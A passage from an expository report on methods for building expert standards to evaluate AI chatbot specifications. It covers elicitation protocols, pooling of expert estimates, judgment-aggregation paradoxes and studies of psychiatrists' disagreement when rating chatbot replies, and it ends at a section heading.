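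The method measures agreement but doesn't require it, and definitions of agreement vary. Suppose 14 panellists rate a rule that lets the clinic's bot contact relatives in an emergency, and ten give it an 8 while four give it a 2. *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations* describes a panel of the same size, including patients' representatives and ethics experts, that rated guidelines on informed consent. By its definition, the panel agrees if no more than four members fall outside the three-point band containing the median, so the clinic's rule would count as appropriate. Under the stricter definition in *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, one rating in the lowest band and one in the highest are enough for disagreement, so the rule would fail. In a Delphi study, the rule's 71% support would pass a 70% threshold but not a 75% one. The clinic should therefore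 choose its definition before it sees any ratings.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is used to estimate numerical quantities. Each expert privately gives a lowest and highest plausible value, a median and quartiles, and software fits a probability distribution to these values. The experts then compare distributions, explain their reasons, and work toward a single distribution for the group. Since they may never fully agree, the facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

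IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts make private estimates, discuss them, and then estimate again in private. The organisers combine the second set by formula, so experts can learn from each other without having to agree on an answer. Burgman and colleagues' workshops followed nearly the same steps. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* lists uses of IDEA in conservation, intelligence analysis, and predicting which research findings will replicate.

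Nobody has shown which protocol works best. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, knew of no well-powered experiment comparing SHELF, IDEA and the Classical Model, and their review does not cover value judgments.

### SHELF and the Classical Model on the same questions

One small study, *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020), compared the two methods directly, using the same ten seed questions and the same three specialists. The specialists were helping to plan a trial of a new test for motor neurone disease, and two of them had helped write the trial's funding application. They first answered alone, then met and agreed on a SHELF distribution for each question. For the Classical Model, the researchers predicted the answer to each question using weights from the other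 nine.

| | Squared error of the best guess (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical Model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

The Classical Model's best estimates were closest to the true values, while SHELF did better on the two scores that evaluate the whole distribution. Both methods beat every individual expert.

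The methods differed much more in how they treated one of the specialists. Four of the questions asked for cases per 100,000 people and the rest for percentages, and on those four this specialist's answers were far from the other two specialists'. The Classical Model gave this specialist no weight, but without those four questions it would have given them 45%, more than either colleague. In the SHELF meeting, the specialist's views moved closer to the others', and Williams and colleagues suggest that the change of scale had caused the outlying answers. Discussion can often reveal whether an expert misjudged the scale or doesn't know the subject, which can't be determined from a score alone.

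The answers about the new test differed too. One quantity was the chance that the new test would catch a patient whom the current test misses for six months. Equal weights produced a distribution with two peaks, in which values near 0.8 and near 1 were likely but values around 0.9 were not, which makes little medical sense. In the SHELF meeting, the specialists with lower estimates raised them after their colleague explained how varied the disease is, and the group settled on a single peak. SHELF's distributions were usually the narrowest, which could mean that the specialists had learned something or that they had made each other overconfident.

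Williams and colleagues conclude that there is some evidence for SHELF, but it is weak. The numbers were small, and when the specialists gave their SHELF answers, they had already tried the questions once and had a facilitator present to explain them. The paper's formulas also don't match Cooke's. Its "information" score measures how far an expert's results depart from perfect calibration, whereas Cooke's measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. If the researchers calculated the weights with the formulas as printed, they didn't quite test the Classical Model.

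### Averaging two experts who disagree

Suppose two psychiatrists estimate what percentage of people treated for self-harm return to hospital within a year. One gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of 8, 10 and 12, and the other gives 28, 30 and 32. The simplest approach is to average the matching numbers, or quantiles:

Q(p) = ½ [Q_A(p) + Q_B(p)].

This gives 18%, 20% and 22%. The panel appears 90% sure that the figure lies between 18% and 22%, although both psychiatrists consider a figure in that range practically impossible.

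The alternative is to average the probabilities that the two give to each possible value:

F(x) = ½ [F_A(x) + F_B(x)],

where F(x) is the probability that the true figure is at most x. The result has one hump around 10 and another around 30, with almost nothing between them. If both psychiatrists' distributions are bell-shaped, the 90% range runs from about 8.4 to 31.6.

Both averages are centred on 20, so comparing only the best guesses would miss the difference. When the organisers average distributions, the variance includes the term (μ_A − μ_B)² / 4, which grows as the experts' means move apart. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, points out that the spread of averaged quantiles doesn't depend on the distance between the means. If the second psychiatrist had answered 58, 60 and 62, the averaged quantiles would be 33, 35 and 37, still a range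 of four points.

There is nevertheless a good argument for averaging quantiles. Two experts can both be well calibrated and still differ because they have seen different evidence. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) explains that averaging their probabilities then gives too wide a distribution, because it adds their disagreement to the uncertainty each has already allowed for. Averaging quantiles also keeps a sensible shape, since two bell curves produce another bell curve. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013) compared the two methods on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation, and averaged quantiles did better whether the averaged probabilities were overconfident or underconfident.

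However, when Cooke averaged experts' quantiles on the 49 panels whose seed questions were used to test performance weights, the results failed the usual 5% calibration test in 28 panels. Averaged distributions failed in two panels with equal weights and in three with performance weights.

The conflicting results probably reflect different kinds of experts. Most of Cooke's experts gave ranges that were too narrow, and averaging narrow ranges produces another narrow range, possibly where no expert put the answer. Economists who follow the same published data are less likely to disagree that much. A clinic that hasn't tested its psychiatrists should average their distributions, and if the result has two peaks, it should report both instead of the 20% between them.

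Neither average works well when experts have different evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert checks the first bed and another checks the second. Neither sees a monster, so each gives the bed they checked a probability of 0.04% and the other two 49.98% each. Averaging the probabilities leaves the third bed at 49.98%, although together the experts have nearly ruled out the other two. Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which puts the third bed at about 95%. Its weakness is that if any expert gives an answer zero probability, the pooled probability is also zero, whatever the other experts think.

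### When majorities contradict themselves

Two statements about confidentiality have no average, so panels usually vote on such statements one at a time. This can go wrong even if every expert is perfectly consistent. Suppose three psychiatrists agree that the bot should contact a user's family without consent if, and only if, contacting them would probably prevent serious harm and preventing such harm justifies breaking a confidence. They vote as follows:

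| | Contact would probably prevent serious harm | Preventing serious harm justifies breaking a confidence | The bot should contact the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Psychiatrist B | Yes | No | No |
| Psychiatrist C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of a panel can accept each premise of an argument while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from the premises. If the panel then publishes whatever the majority supports, its consensus document will contradict itself, and no member will agree with all of it. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it earlier in courts with several judges.

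Such a document would be a poor standard for a machine, because a consistent draft could match the panel on at most two of the three statements, while a self-contradictory one could match it on all three. For example, a consistent draft that accepts both premises has to disagree with the panel on the conclusion.

Deriving the conclusion from the premises the majority accepts makes the document consistent, but the document may contain a rule that nobody supports. In List and Pettit's example, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each will support this only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different premise, so every premise passes by two votes to one and the sacrifice is approved, even though all three workers oppose it.

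The problem extends beyond majority voting. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective judgments if it accepts any combination of consistent individual views, gives every member the same say, and decides every statement by the same rule. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) explains that majority judgments can be inconsistent whenever three or more possible verdicts clash as a set but become compatible once any one is dropped. A constitution of any length probably contains many such sets.

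Even a consistent list may not settle a case, because constitutions rarely specify how to combine principles that favor different verdicts. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) proposes measuring how much the method of combination matters by applying the same principles in several ways, such as taking a vote across them or using only the most accurate relevant one, and counting how often the verdicts match.

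### Ways out for a panel

In the clinic's case, evidence could remove the contradiction, because the first premise is a matter of fact. If records showed that contacting families prevents serious harm, psychiatrist C would change sides and a consistent majority would favour contact. If they showed that it doesn't, all three would reject contact. A panel should therefore settle what it can about the facts before it votes on a rule. This won't help when the experts reject different value premises.

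A higher voting threshold can also prevent contradictions. If three linked statements each have more than two-thirds support, fewer than a third of the members reject each one, so at least one member must accept all three. If that member's views are consistent, the three statements are too. For k linked statements, List and Pettit give the threshold as more than (k − 1)/k. A typical Delphi threshold of 70% is high enough for up to three linked statements, and 80% is high enough for up to four. For 20 statements, support would have to exceed 95%, which on most panels means unanimity. A higher threshold also leaves more questions open. In the clinic's example, the panel would endorse nothing, because each verdict has exactly two-thirds support.

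The panel could instead **vote on whole documents**, each internally consistent. *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (2018) studies voting rules that return only complete, consistent sets of verdicts. A natural rule of this kind picks the set closest to the majority's verdicts, but here it produces a three-way tie, since each psychiatrist differs from the majority on exactly one statement. Majorities can also prefer one draft to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Still, voting on whole documents ensures that the winner is consistent and gives voters a chance to notice omissions.

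Deliberation may help even if it doesn't produce full agreement. A panel with an odd number of members reaches consistent majority verdicts if its members can be lined up so that, on every statement, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. Psychiatrists who came to see their disagreement as a single trade-off between privacy and safety might line up this way. List suggests that expert panels may be less prone to contradictions than large electorates because their members are more alike. But a panel may also converge because everyone defers to the head of department, and readers can't tell from the final document which happened.

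The last option is to **report several schools of thought**. Williams and colleagues suggest that experts who can't agree might produce two separate group distributions, and Cooke notes that some researchers oppose combining experts at all unless a policy decision requires it. Reporting several schools is the most informative choice for testing a machine's draft, because the clinic could see that the draft matches the psychiatrists who put confidentiality first but not the others. With enough schools, though, almost any draft will match one of them. The bot also needs a single set of rules, and voting between whole documents is a safer way to choose them than voting on each statement.

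### When a model helps to make the standard

Human panels have begun to use AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, language models helped summarise the experts' written feedback. *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) gave a model a larger role. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro synthesised the published evidence and helped a human facilitator write the questionnaire. Six senior experts then rated every item in a single round and gave reasons, and the facilitator judged how far they agreed.

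Speed and Metwally first tested whether Gemini could reproduce the conclusions of six published expert statements. They report full agreement on 38 of 40 propositions, although their discussion section gives 84% of 32. Gemini then answered 20 questions about insomnia alongside a new panel of six specialists, and its ratings fell on the same side as the majority's for 19 of them. The exception was a newer class of sleeping drug, which Gemini endorsed without reservation while the specialists worried about the lack of long-term data.

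This is weak evidence that Gemini can reach expert conclusions independently. The researchers told it to use only sources from before each original panel met, but it may well have seen the published statements in training, and an instruction can't remove what it learned there. For the insomnia questions, according to the methods section, Gemini was allowed sources up to February 2025, after the original panel's recommendations came out in 2024.

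In the full trials, the experts reached some form of consensus on 132 of 143 items about endurance training and, by the published breakdown, on all 159 about strength training. But 94 of those 159 were "conditional consensus", meaning that the ratings varied but the facilitator judged that the experts' reasons could be reconciled. A different facilitator might have found less agreement. Google funded the study and employed both authors.

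A hybrid panel's guidance can't serve as an independent standard for testing the model that helped produce it, or probably for testing others with similar training. If Gemini's summary left out an important study, the experts might overlook it too, and the shared omission would look like agreement. The guidance may still be good, because a model can cover more of the literature, and human organisers also steer a panel when they summarise evidence.

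The clinic could keep its standard independent by having the psychiatrists write their rules and record their ratings before they see anything from a model. It could also measure the model's influence by giving a random half of the panel a summary written by the AI and the other half one written by a person. If the psychiatrists who read the AI's summary agreed more with the AI's draft than the others did, the difference would show roughly how much of their agreement came from the summary.

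## Why experts disagree, and what that does to a comparison

Two of the clinic's psychiatrists rate the same reply from the bot, and one gives it 4 out of 5 while the other gives it 2. One of them may have made a slip, such as misreading the reply or clicking the wrong number. They may be relying on different evidence, for instance because only one has read the research on crisis numbers. They may have read the question differently, with one taking "safe" to mean that the reply does no harm and the other taking it to mean that the reply does everything it should. Or they may agree on all of this and still weigh privacy against safety differently. The ratings are the same in every case, but slips only make the panel a less precise standard, whereas a difference in values may mean that there is no single standard to compare a draft with.

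Researchers who study how people label data for AI systems have drawn up similar lists of causes. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes one consisting of sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They argue that the cause of disagreement matters because different causes need different remedies. Retraining raters may prevent errors, for example, but it won't fix unclear instructions. They describe managers who blamed annotators for low agreement and refused to pay them, when the task itself was probably ambiguous or impossible.

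### Telling the causes apart

Having each psychiatrist rate the same messages twice shows how much of the disagreement could come from slips. Suppose each psychiatrist gives the wrong verdict by accident on 5% of messages. One psychiatrist's two verdicts will then differ on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of messages. Two psychiatrists with the same settled views will differ equally often. If two psychiatrists actually differ on 30% of messages, slips can't be the main reason.

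Few researchers check whether people give the same answer when asked again. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which only 56 reported asking the same person twice. Repeat answers can be inconsistent, even among experts. In one study of breast biopsies, pathologists who saw the same slide again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time for a borderline condition called atypia.

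In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested repeat ratings on a question of value. They asked 404 laypeople which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Participants completed three to five sessions, each of which included the same six comparisons twice. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the considerations favored different patients. But a changed answer isn't always a slip. Some participants seemed to settle on a simpler rule over time, while others varied without any clear pattern. Repeat ratings therefore tend to overstate slips, unless people remember their earlier answers.

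A check that takes less work is to have the raters look again at the cases they disagreed on. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, did this while seeing one another's choices. They corrected their errors and sorted the remaining disagreements by cause, with one category for disagreements that followed from an earlier one. For example, two psychiatrists who disagree about whether a message hints at suicide will also disagree about whether the bot should have asked about it, and the clinic should count that as one disagreement. But a psychiatrist who sees that two colleagues made the other choice may call an honest judgment an error.

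The clinic can test whether experts disagree because they have different evidence by giving everyone the same case history and research summary and asking them to rate the reply again. It can test whether they read the question differently by rewording it. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", where annotators may label Berlin as a place or an organisation until someone tells them which to use. Better instructions can't help when the case lacks information, as when annotators must decide whether a reclaimed slur is hateful without knowing who wrote it.

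The largest set of data on these causes comes from HealthBench, a medical benchmark in which physicians judged whether chatbot replies met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. For some cases, other physicians had recorded whether the user's message left anything uncertain, and why. Disagreement was 13.2% where nothing was uncertain, 13.4% where the only uncertainty was that medicine had no clear answer, and 28.0% where context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous. Supplying the missing information should therefore remove some disagreement, but probably not most of it, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation. No physician rated the same case twice, so slips could account for much of the rest.

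If a disagreement remains after all these checks, the clinic can interview the psychiatrists about their reasons. Interviews are the most direct test for differing values, but also the easiest to misread, because people can give good reasons for a rating that weren't their actual reasons for it. The evidence would be more convincing if each psychiatrist stated a principle in advance and that principle then predicted their ratings.

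### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, examined a situation almost identical to the clinic's. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. The messages varied in severity and in how openly the user described the problem. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote 90 replies each, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written which reply.

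Each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, with a written description of each score. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and discussing practice ratings. Afterwards, each gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | Alpha | Mean, rater A | Mean, rater B | Mean, rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
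| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

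All eight ICCs are well below 0.40, the level under which a common convention rates agreement as poor. The alpha of −0.203 on boundaries means that the psychiatrists disagreed more than they would have if their scores had been pooled and reassigned at random. Judges can produce a negative alpha without ranking the replies in opposite orders. If one judge gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither judge ranked any reply above another.

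Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a 2 on boundaries. Jafari and colleagues point out that C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that rater A gave a 4, but that is barely more than C's overall rate.

The psychiatrists disagreed modestly more about suicide than about ADHD. Their scores lay 0.598 points from the average for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 for replies about ADHD. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.024 to 0.256. The figure for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations was 0.602, marginally higher than for suicidal thoughts. But of the ten replies that the psychiatrists disagreed about most, seven were about suicide or self-harm.

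The psychiatrists described three different approaches in the interviews. Rater A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly generous to replies that couldn't. Rater B worried about replies that were safe but so cold that the user would close the chat and never try again. Rater C stressed that users differ in culture and circumstances that a chatbot can't see. C therefore gave high marks for boundaries only when a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A required only that the reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that an average of the three would represent none of them.

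### How much of this was about values?

The dispute over disclaimers probably involves values, but the wording of the scale may have made it look larger. A score of 2 on boundaries means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role. A reply with no disclaimer that doesn't overstep fits neither description. C seems to have scored such replies on the missing disclaimer, and A on whether they overstepped. The researchers could have asked separately whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it needed to. The psychiatrists would surely have agreed on most answers to the first question, and any remaining disagreement would have been easier to interpret.

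The harm scores fit the interpretation less well than Jafari and colleagues suggest. They take C's high scores for severity and likelihood of harm to mean that C found the replies more dangerous than the other experts did, which would match C's strictness elsewhere. But a 5 on the printed scales means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently found the replies the least dangerous. C might reasonably think the replies are harmless but still inadequate, though that is a different philosophy from the one in the paper. If C instead used the scale backwards, some of the disagreement is an error. A short follow-up question could have settled which it was.

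Disagreement about correctness is also hard to explain by rival philosophies. The correctness scale mostly concerns whether a reply conforms to clinical evidence, yet the psychiatrists agreed no better on it than on empathy. One likely reason is that the replies were too similar. The four capable models probably wrote few replies with serious factual errors, and even careful raters get a low ICC when the replies differ little in correctness.

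Accidental rating errors may also have contributed to the disagreement. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how consistently each would have rated the same reply a second time.

### Three raters, short texts and little training

Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such disagreement is. Jafari and colleagues accept this and call their study an existence proof that qualified people can seriously disagree when using a carefully prepared rubric. That is fair, but in a panel of three, one person's reading of one scale can produce the most striking number in the table, so the figure for boundaries is weak evidence about psychiatrists in general.

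The short texts are a bigger problem for the conclusion about values. Psychiatrists normally know something about the patient, but here they saw only one message and one reply. Rater B said that raters have to picture the user, and that "I might imagine a different person than you do." Two psychiatrists who imagine different patients are in effect working from different evidence, even if their values are identical. Jafari and colleagues respond that longer conversations would supply context but might also create new disagreements.

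They object to the suggestion of more training because experts who discuss the ratings for long enough may simply conform. They add that the psychiatrists had understood the task, and that discussion can't uncover a correct answer where none exists. The worry about conformity is reasonable. The other two arguments hold for some questions, such as whether a chatbot should always disclose that it is an AI, but not for whether a reply contradicts the clinical evidence.

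*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) found far better agreement on a similar task, which shows that clinicians can rate chatbots consistently, even on suicide risk. Alpha was 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82). Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns, with three clinicians rating each conversation. They had training, a 30-item form, and feedback after every 30 conversations.

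It isn't clear which of the many differences between the studies mattered. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians had longer texts, more specific questions and more training. Their ratings were also more spread out, with substantial numbers in every category from best practice to high potential for harm. All six clinicians worked for one company, Spring Health, and Bentley and colleagues say this may have inflated agreement.

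The form also built in an answer to one of the questions that divided the psychiatrists, because chatbots lose points on it for not mentioning that they are AIs. Clinicians could agree on which chatbots left this out without agreeing that leaving it out was wrong. Clearer wording can therefore remove a disagreement about values from the ratings by writing one side's answer into the rubric. If the clinic did this, it should record who chose that answer.

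### A fault or a finding

People who build safety benchmarks also differ over what low agreement means. Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five of them for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026). One, who works on evaluation methods, saw low reliability as a defect that the field should work harder to fix, because an unreliable benchmark can't be valid. Another, who builds mental health benchmarks, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what is harmful. This developer had organised training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of annotation to raise agreement. A third considered safety subjective, since the stereotypes people worry about vary around the world, and wanted a benchmark to cover the full range of views without enforcing a single correct one.

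Five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts and social media, can't show how common each attitude is. But the attitudes conflict less than they seem to, because some disagreements come from slips or unclear questions, which are faults, while others come from differences in values, which a benchmark's users need to know about. It would be a mistake for developers to choose a response before finding the cause of a disagreement. More training could pressure psychiatrists into hiding a real disagreement about confidentiality, and a policy of preserving every view could keep answers that someone clicked by accident.

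### How much agreement a noisy panel allows

If all the disagreement were random error, the clinic could use the Spearman-Brown formula to calculate how closely even an excellent draft should match its panel. The formula, which also gave the reliability of the sociologists' average grades, is R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where R is the reliability of the average of k raters, each with reliability r.

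For all eight factors together, Jafari and colleagues report a single-rater ICC of 0.269. With three raters, R is 0.807 / 1.538 = 0.525, which is also the figure they report. To reach 0.8, a common target, the panel would need

k = 0.8 × (1 − 0.269) / (0.269 × 0.2) = 10.9,

or eleven psychiatrists. For boundaries alone, where r is 0.087, it would need 42.

We can treat the panel's average score for a reply as a true score plus random error, where the true score is the average that an unlimited number of similar psychiatrists would give. The reliability, R, is the share of the variation in the panel's averages that comes from true scores. A perfect specification would reproduce the true scores exactly but couldn't predict the errors, so its correlation with the panel's averages would be √R, or only 0.71 when R is 0.5.

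| Psychiatrists on the panel | Reliability of their average | Correlation for a perfect specification | Correlation for one more psychiatrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

These figures are approximate and probably a little low, because a rater's consistent harshness lowers this version of the ICC but doesn't affect a correlation. Still, if a draft's scores correlated at 0.70 with the average of three psychiatrists, the clinic might think the draft mediocre when 0.70 was about the highest correlation possible with such a panel.

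The last column helps readers avoid the opposite mistake, overrating a model. Any two of the three psychiatrists correlate at only 0.27, but a fourth who was no better than the others would correlate at 0.38 with the average of those three. A model that reached 0.38 would therefore seem to outperform the experts if compared with the 0.27, although it would only be as good as one of them.

*What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, warns against this inference. Two experts agreed with each other at kappas of 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 on three qualities, while two models agreed with the experts' average at between 0.63 and 0.72. On the quality where the experts agreed least, both models seemed to do better. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, a third expert compared with that same average would be expected to score about 0.48. The models still exceeded this,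 but the experts' 0.40 came from 60 cases and had an interval from 0.04 to 0.64, which is too wide to conclude that the models were better.

### When the errors aren't random

The calculations above assume that all the experts are trying to estimate the same score and that their errors are independent and cancel out. Careless mistakes often fit these assumptions, but differences in values don't. Suppose half of all psychiatrists would give a reply a 5 and the other half would give it a 1. The average is 3, and a larger panel only estimates that average more reliably. A panel of a hundred would give the clinic a highly reliable standard, but none of the psychiatrists would accept 3 as the right score.

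The disagreement in Jafari and colleagues' ratings looks systematic. Rater A scored above rater C in 52% of comparisons and below in 15%. The clinic couldn't correct for this by subtracting each rater's average, because C was stricter than A on boundaries but more generous on harm.

The clinic can't tell which problem it has from a correlation with the average. A panel could be split evenly between psychiatrists who put confidentiality first and psychiatrists who put safety first. If nobody makes slips, and the two groups' scores are equally spread out but uncorrelated, a draft that exactly matches the confidentiality group's scores will correlate with the panel's average at 1/√2, again 0.71. The same number could come from a perfect draft and a noisy panel, or from a draft that matches one side of a real dispute. Adding psychiatrists would help to tell these apart, because the correlation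 would rise towards 1 in the first case and stay near 0.71 in the second.

When questions have right answers, disagreement limits how accurate the experts can be as a group. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) notes that two experts who disagree can't both be entirely correct. If they differ on 20% of questions, at least one is wrong each time, so their average accuracy can't exceed 90%. But the paper also points out that logic can't establish whether a test has a correct answer key, and the 90% limit doesn't apply without one.

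### Choosing what to compare a draft with

Suppose ten psychiatrists rate a reply in which the bot contacts a user's sister without permission because of a possible overdose. Six give it 5 and four give it 1. The clinic has to decide what a draft specification should match.

The psychiatrists' average score is 3.4. A draft that scores the reply 3 comes closest, missing by 0.4 points, even though it agrees with none of them. A draft that agrees with the six misses by 1.6, and one that agrees with the four misses by 2.4. An average makes sense when the psychiatrists are estimating the same thing with some error, such as how likely the user is to be in danger, but it is a poor target when they disagree about a principle.

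The majority view is at least one that some experts hold. But using it as the target treats a vote of six to four the same as a vote of ten to none, and counts a draft that sides with the four as wrong. The choice of target matters little when experts mostly agree. Bentley and colleagues compared a GPT-4o judge with the clinicians' majority verdict and with the verdict of the one doctoral-level psychologist on each case, and got alphas of 0.81 and 0.80. The psychologist had been outvoted in only seven of the 113 cases where the clinicians split two to one.

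Keeping the full spread, 60% to 40%, preserves the most information. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend it because a benchmark could then distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. But estimating the spread takes a fairly large panel. If the profession splits 60–40, three randomly chosen psychiatrists will be unanimous 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), and two will agree 52% of the time. In HealthBench, 94% of cases had only two raters. The spread will also include any slips unless the clinic has removed them first.

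A specification also has trouble with this target because it normally gives one verdict per case, which can't match a 60–40 split. The clinic could instead ask a model to predict the split, but that would test the wrong skill, as predicting patients' survey answers would.

For disputed values, comparing the draft with each school separately is more useful. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their clinical framework before they rate anything, so that their ratings can be labeled with it. The clinic should define the schools before it sees the ratings. Otherwise, it could define them so that its preferred draft matches one. It would also need several psychiatrists from each school. Jafari and colleagues had only one for each of their three frameworks, so they couldn't distinguish a school's views from one person's habits.

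Some psychiatrists may change their minds during the study, and the clinic then also has to decide which of their answers to use. Keswani and colleagues argue that the choice depends on why the answer changed. If a psychiatrist reconsidered after hearing a good argument, the later answer is the better target. If the answer changed because the psychiatrist was tired, neither answer deserves special weight, and the clinic could ask again on another day.

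Jafari and colleagues also propose using strong disagreement as a signal that a chatbot should act more conservatively or hand the case to a person. Acting conservatively doesn't help in the sister's case, because psychiatrists who disagree about contacting her also disagree about which choice is cautious. Both groups might accept handing the case to a clinician on call. A draft that hands off such cases could be better than one that always sides with the majority, but the clinic would find this out only if its rating form allowed "ask a human" as an answer.

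## The trouble with a single expert panel as the standard

Even if the clinic's psychiatrists agreed about every message, another group might have agreed on something else. In 1990 the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, listed reproducibility among the qualities of a good clinical guideline. A guideline is reproducible if "another set of experts would produce essentially the same statements" from the same evidence and methods, and if practitioners then apply those statements consistently. The Institute treated validity as a separate quality, which a guideline has if following it leads to the projected health outcomes and costs.

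Testing reproducibility requires giving the same task and evidence to a second, independently chosen panel. In *Attributes of Good Practice Guidelines*, a chapter of the same report, the Institute's committee called such replications "almost unknown given the expense" and cited only one attempt, at RAND. *Tools for assessing the content of guidelines are needed* (Eikermann, Holzmann et al., 2014) examined five of the usual quality checklists, including AGREE II, and found that none allows a thorough check of whether the recommendations are reliable or valid. They mostly check whether guideline writers documented their process. A guideline can therefore score well and be officially endorsed even though nobody knows whether a second panel would have written the same one.

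### Three panels, the same scenarios

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, fully replicated the RAND/UCLA method for hysterectomy and coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart. For each procedure they convened three panels of nine experts from several specialties, drawn at random from specialty societies' nominees, so the panels differed only by chance. Each panel separately rated the same clinical scenarios from 1 to 9. The researchers used the final ratings to classify the procedure in each scenario as inappropriate or not and, for revascularisation, also as necessary or not.

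| | Agreement between pairs of panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Heart procedure inappropriate | 95%, 94%, 96% | 0.52 |
| Heart procedure necessary | 93%, 92%, 92% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate | 88%, 70%, 74% | 0.51 |

The panels had 95% agreement but a kappa of only 0.52 because they seldom judged the heart procedure inappropriate. With 5% observed disagreement, a kappa of 0.52 means that chance alone would produce disagreement on 0.05 / 0.48, or about 10.4%, of scenarios. If every panel judges the procedure inappropriate in a share q of scenarios, chance disagreement is 2q(1 − q), so q is about 5.5%. Out of 1,000 scenarios, each panel would then judge about 55 inappropriate, and any two panels would have only about 30 of these in common. Most of their agreement would come from the roughly 920 scenarios that neither panel judged inappropriate.

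Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to the records of people who had undergone the operations. The proportion of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100%, meaning it was about twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's. The proportion classed as necessary varied by 20%. They concluded that such criteria may be useful for comparing levels of care between populations but should not by themselves direct the care of individual patients.

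The hysterectomy figures show the risk of comparing a machine with only one panel. The two low figures, 70% and 74%, must involve the same panel, because any two of the three pairs have a panel in common. The other two panels agreed with each other on 88% of scenarios. Suppose somebody had submitted the odd panel's ratings to a journal as a language model's output, with one of the other panels as the standard. Reviewers would probably have concluded that the model fell well short of expert judgment, although nine nominated specialists had produced the ratings. If the odd panel had been the standard, both of the others would have looked inadequate.

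### Who sits on the panel

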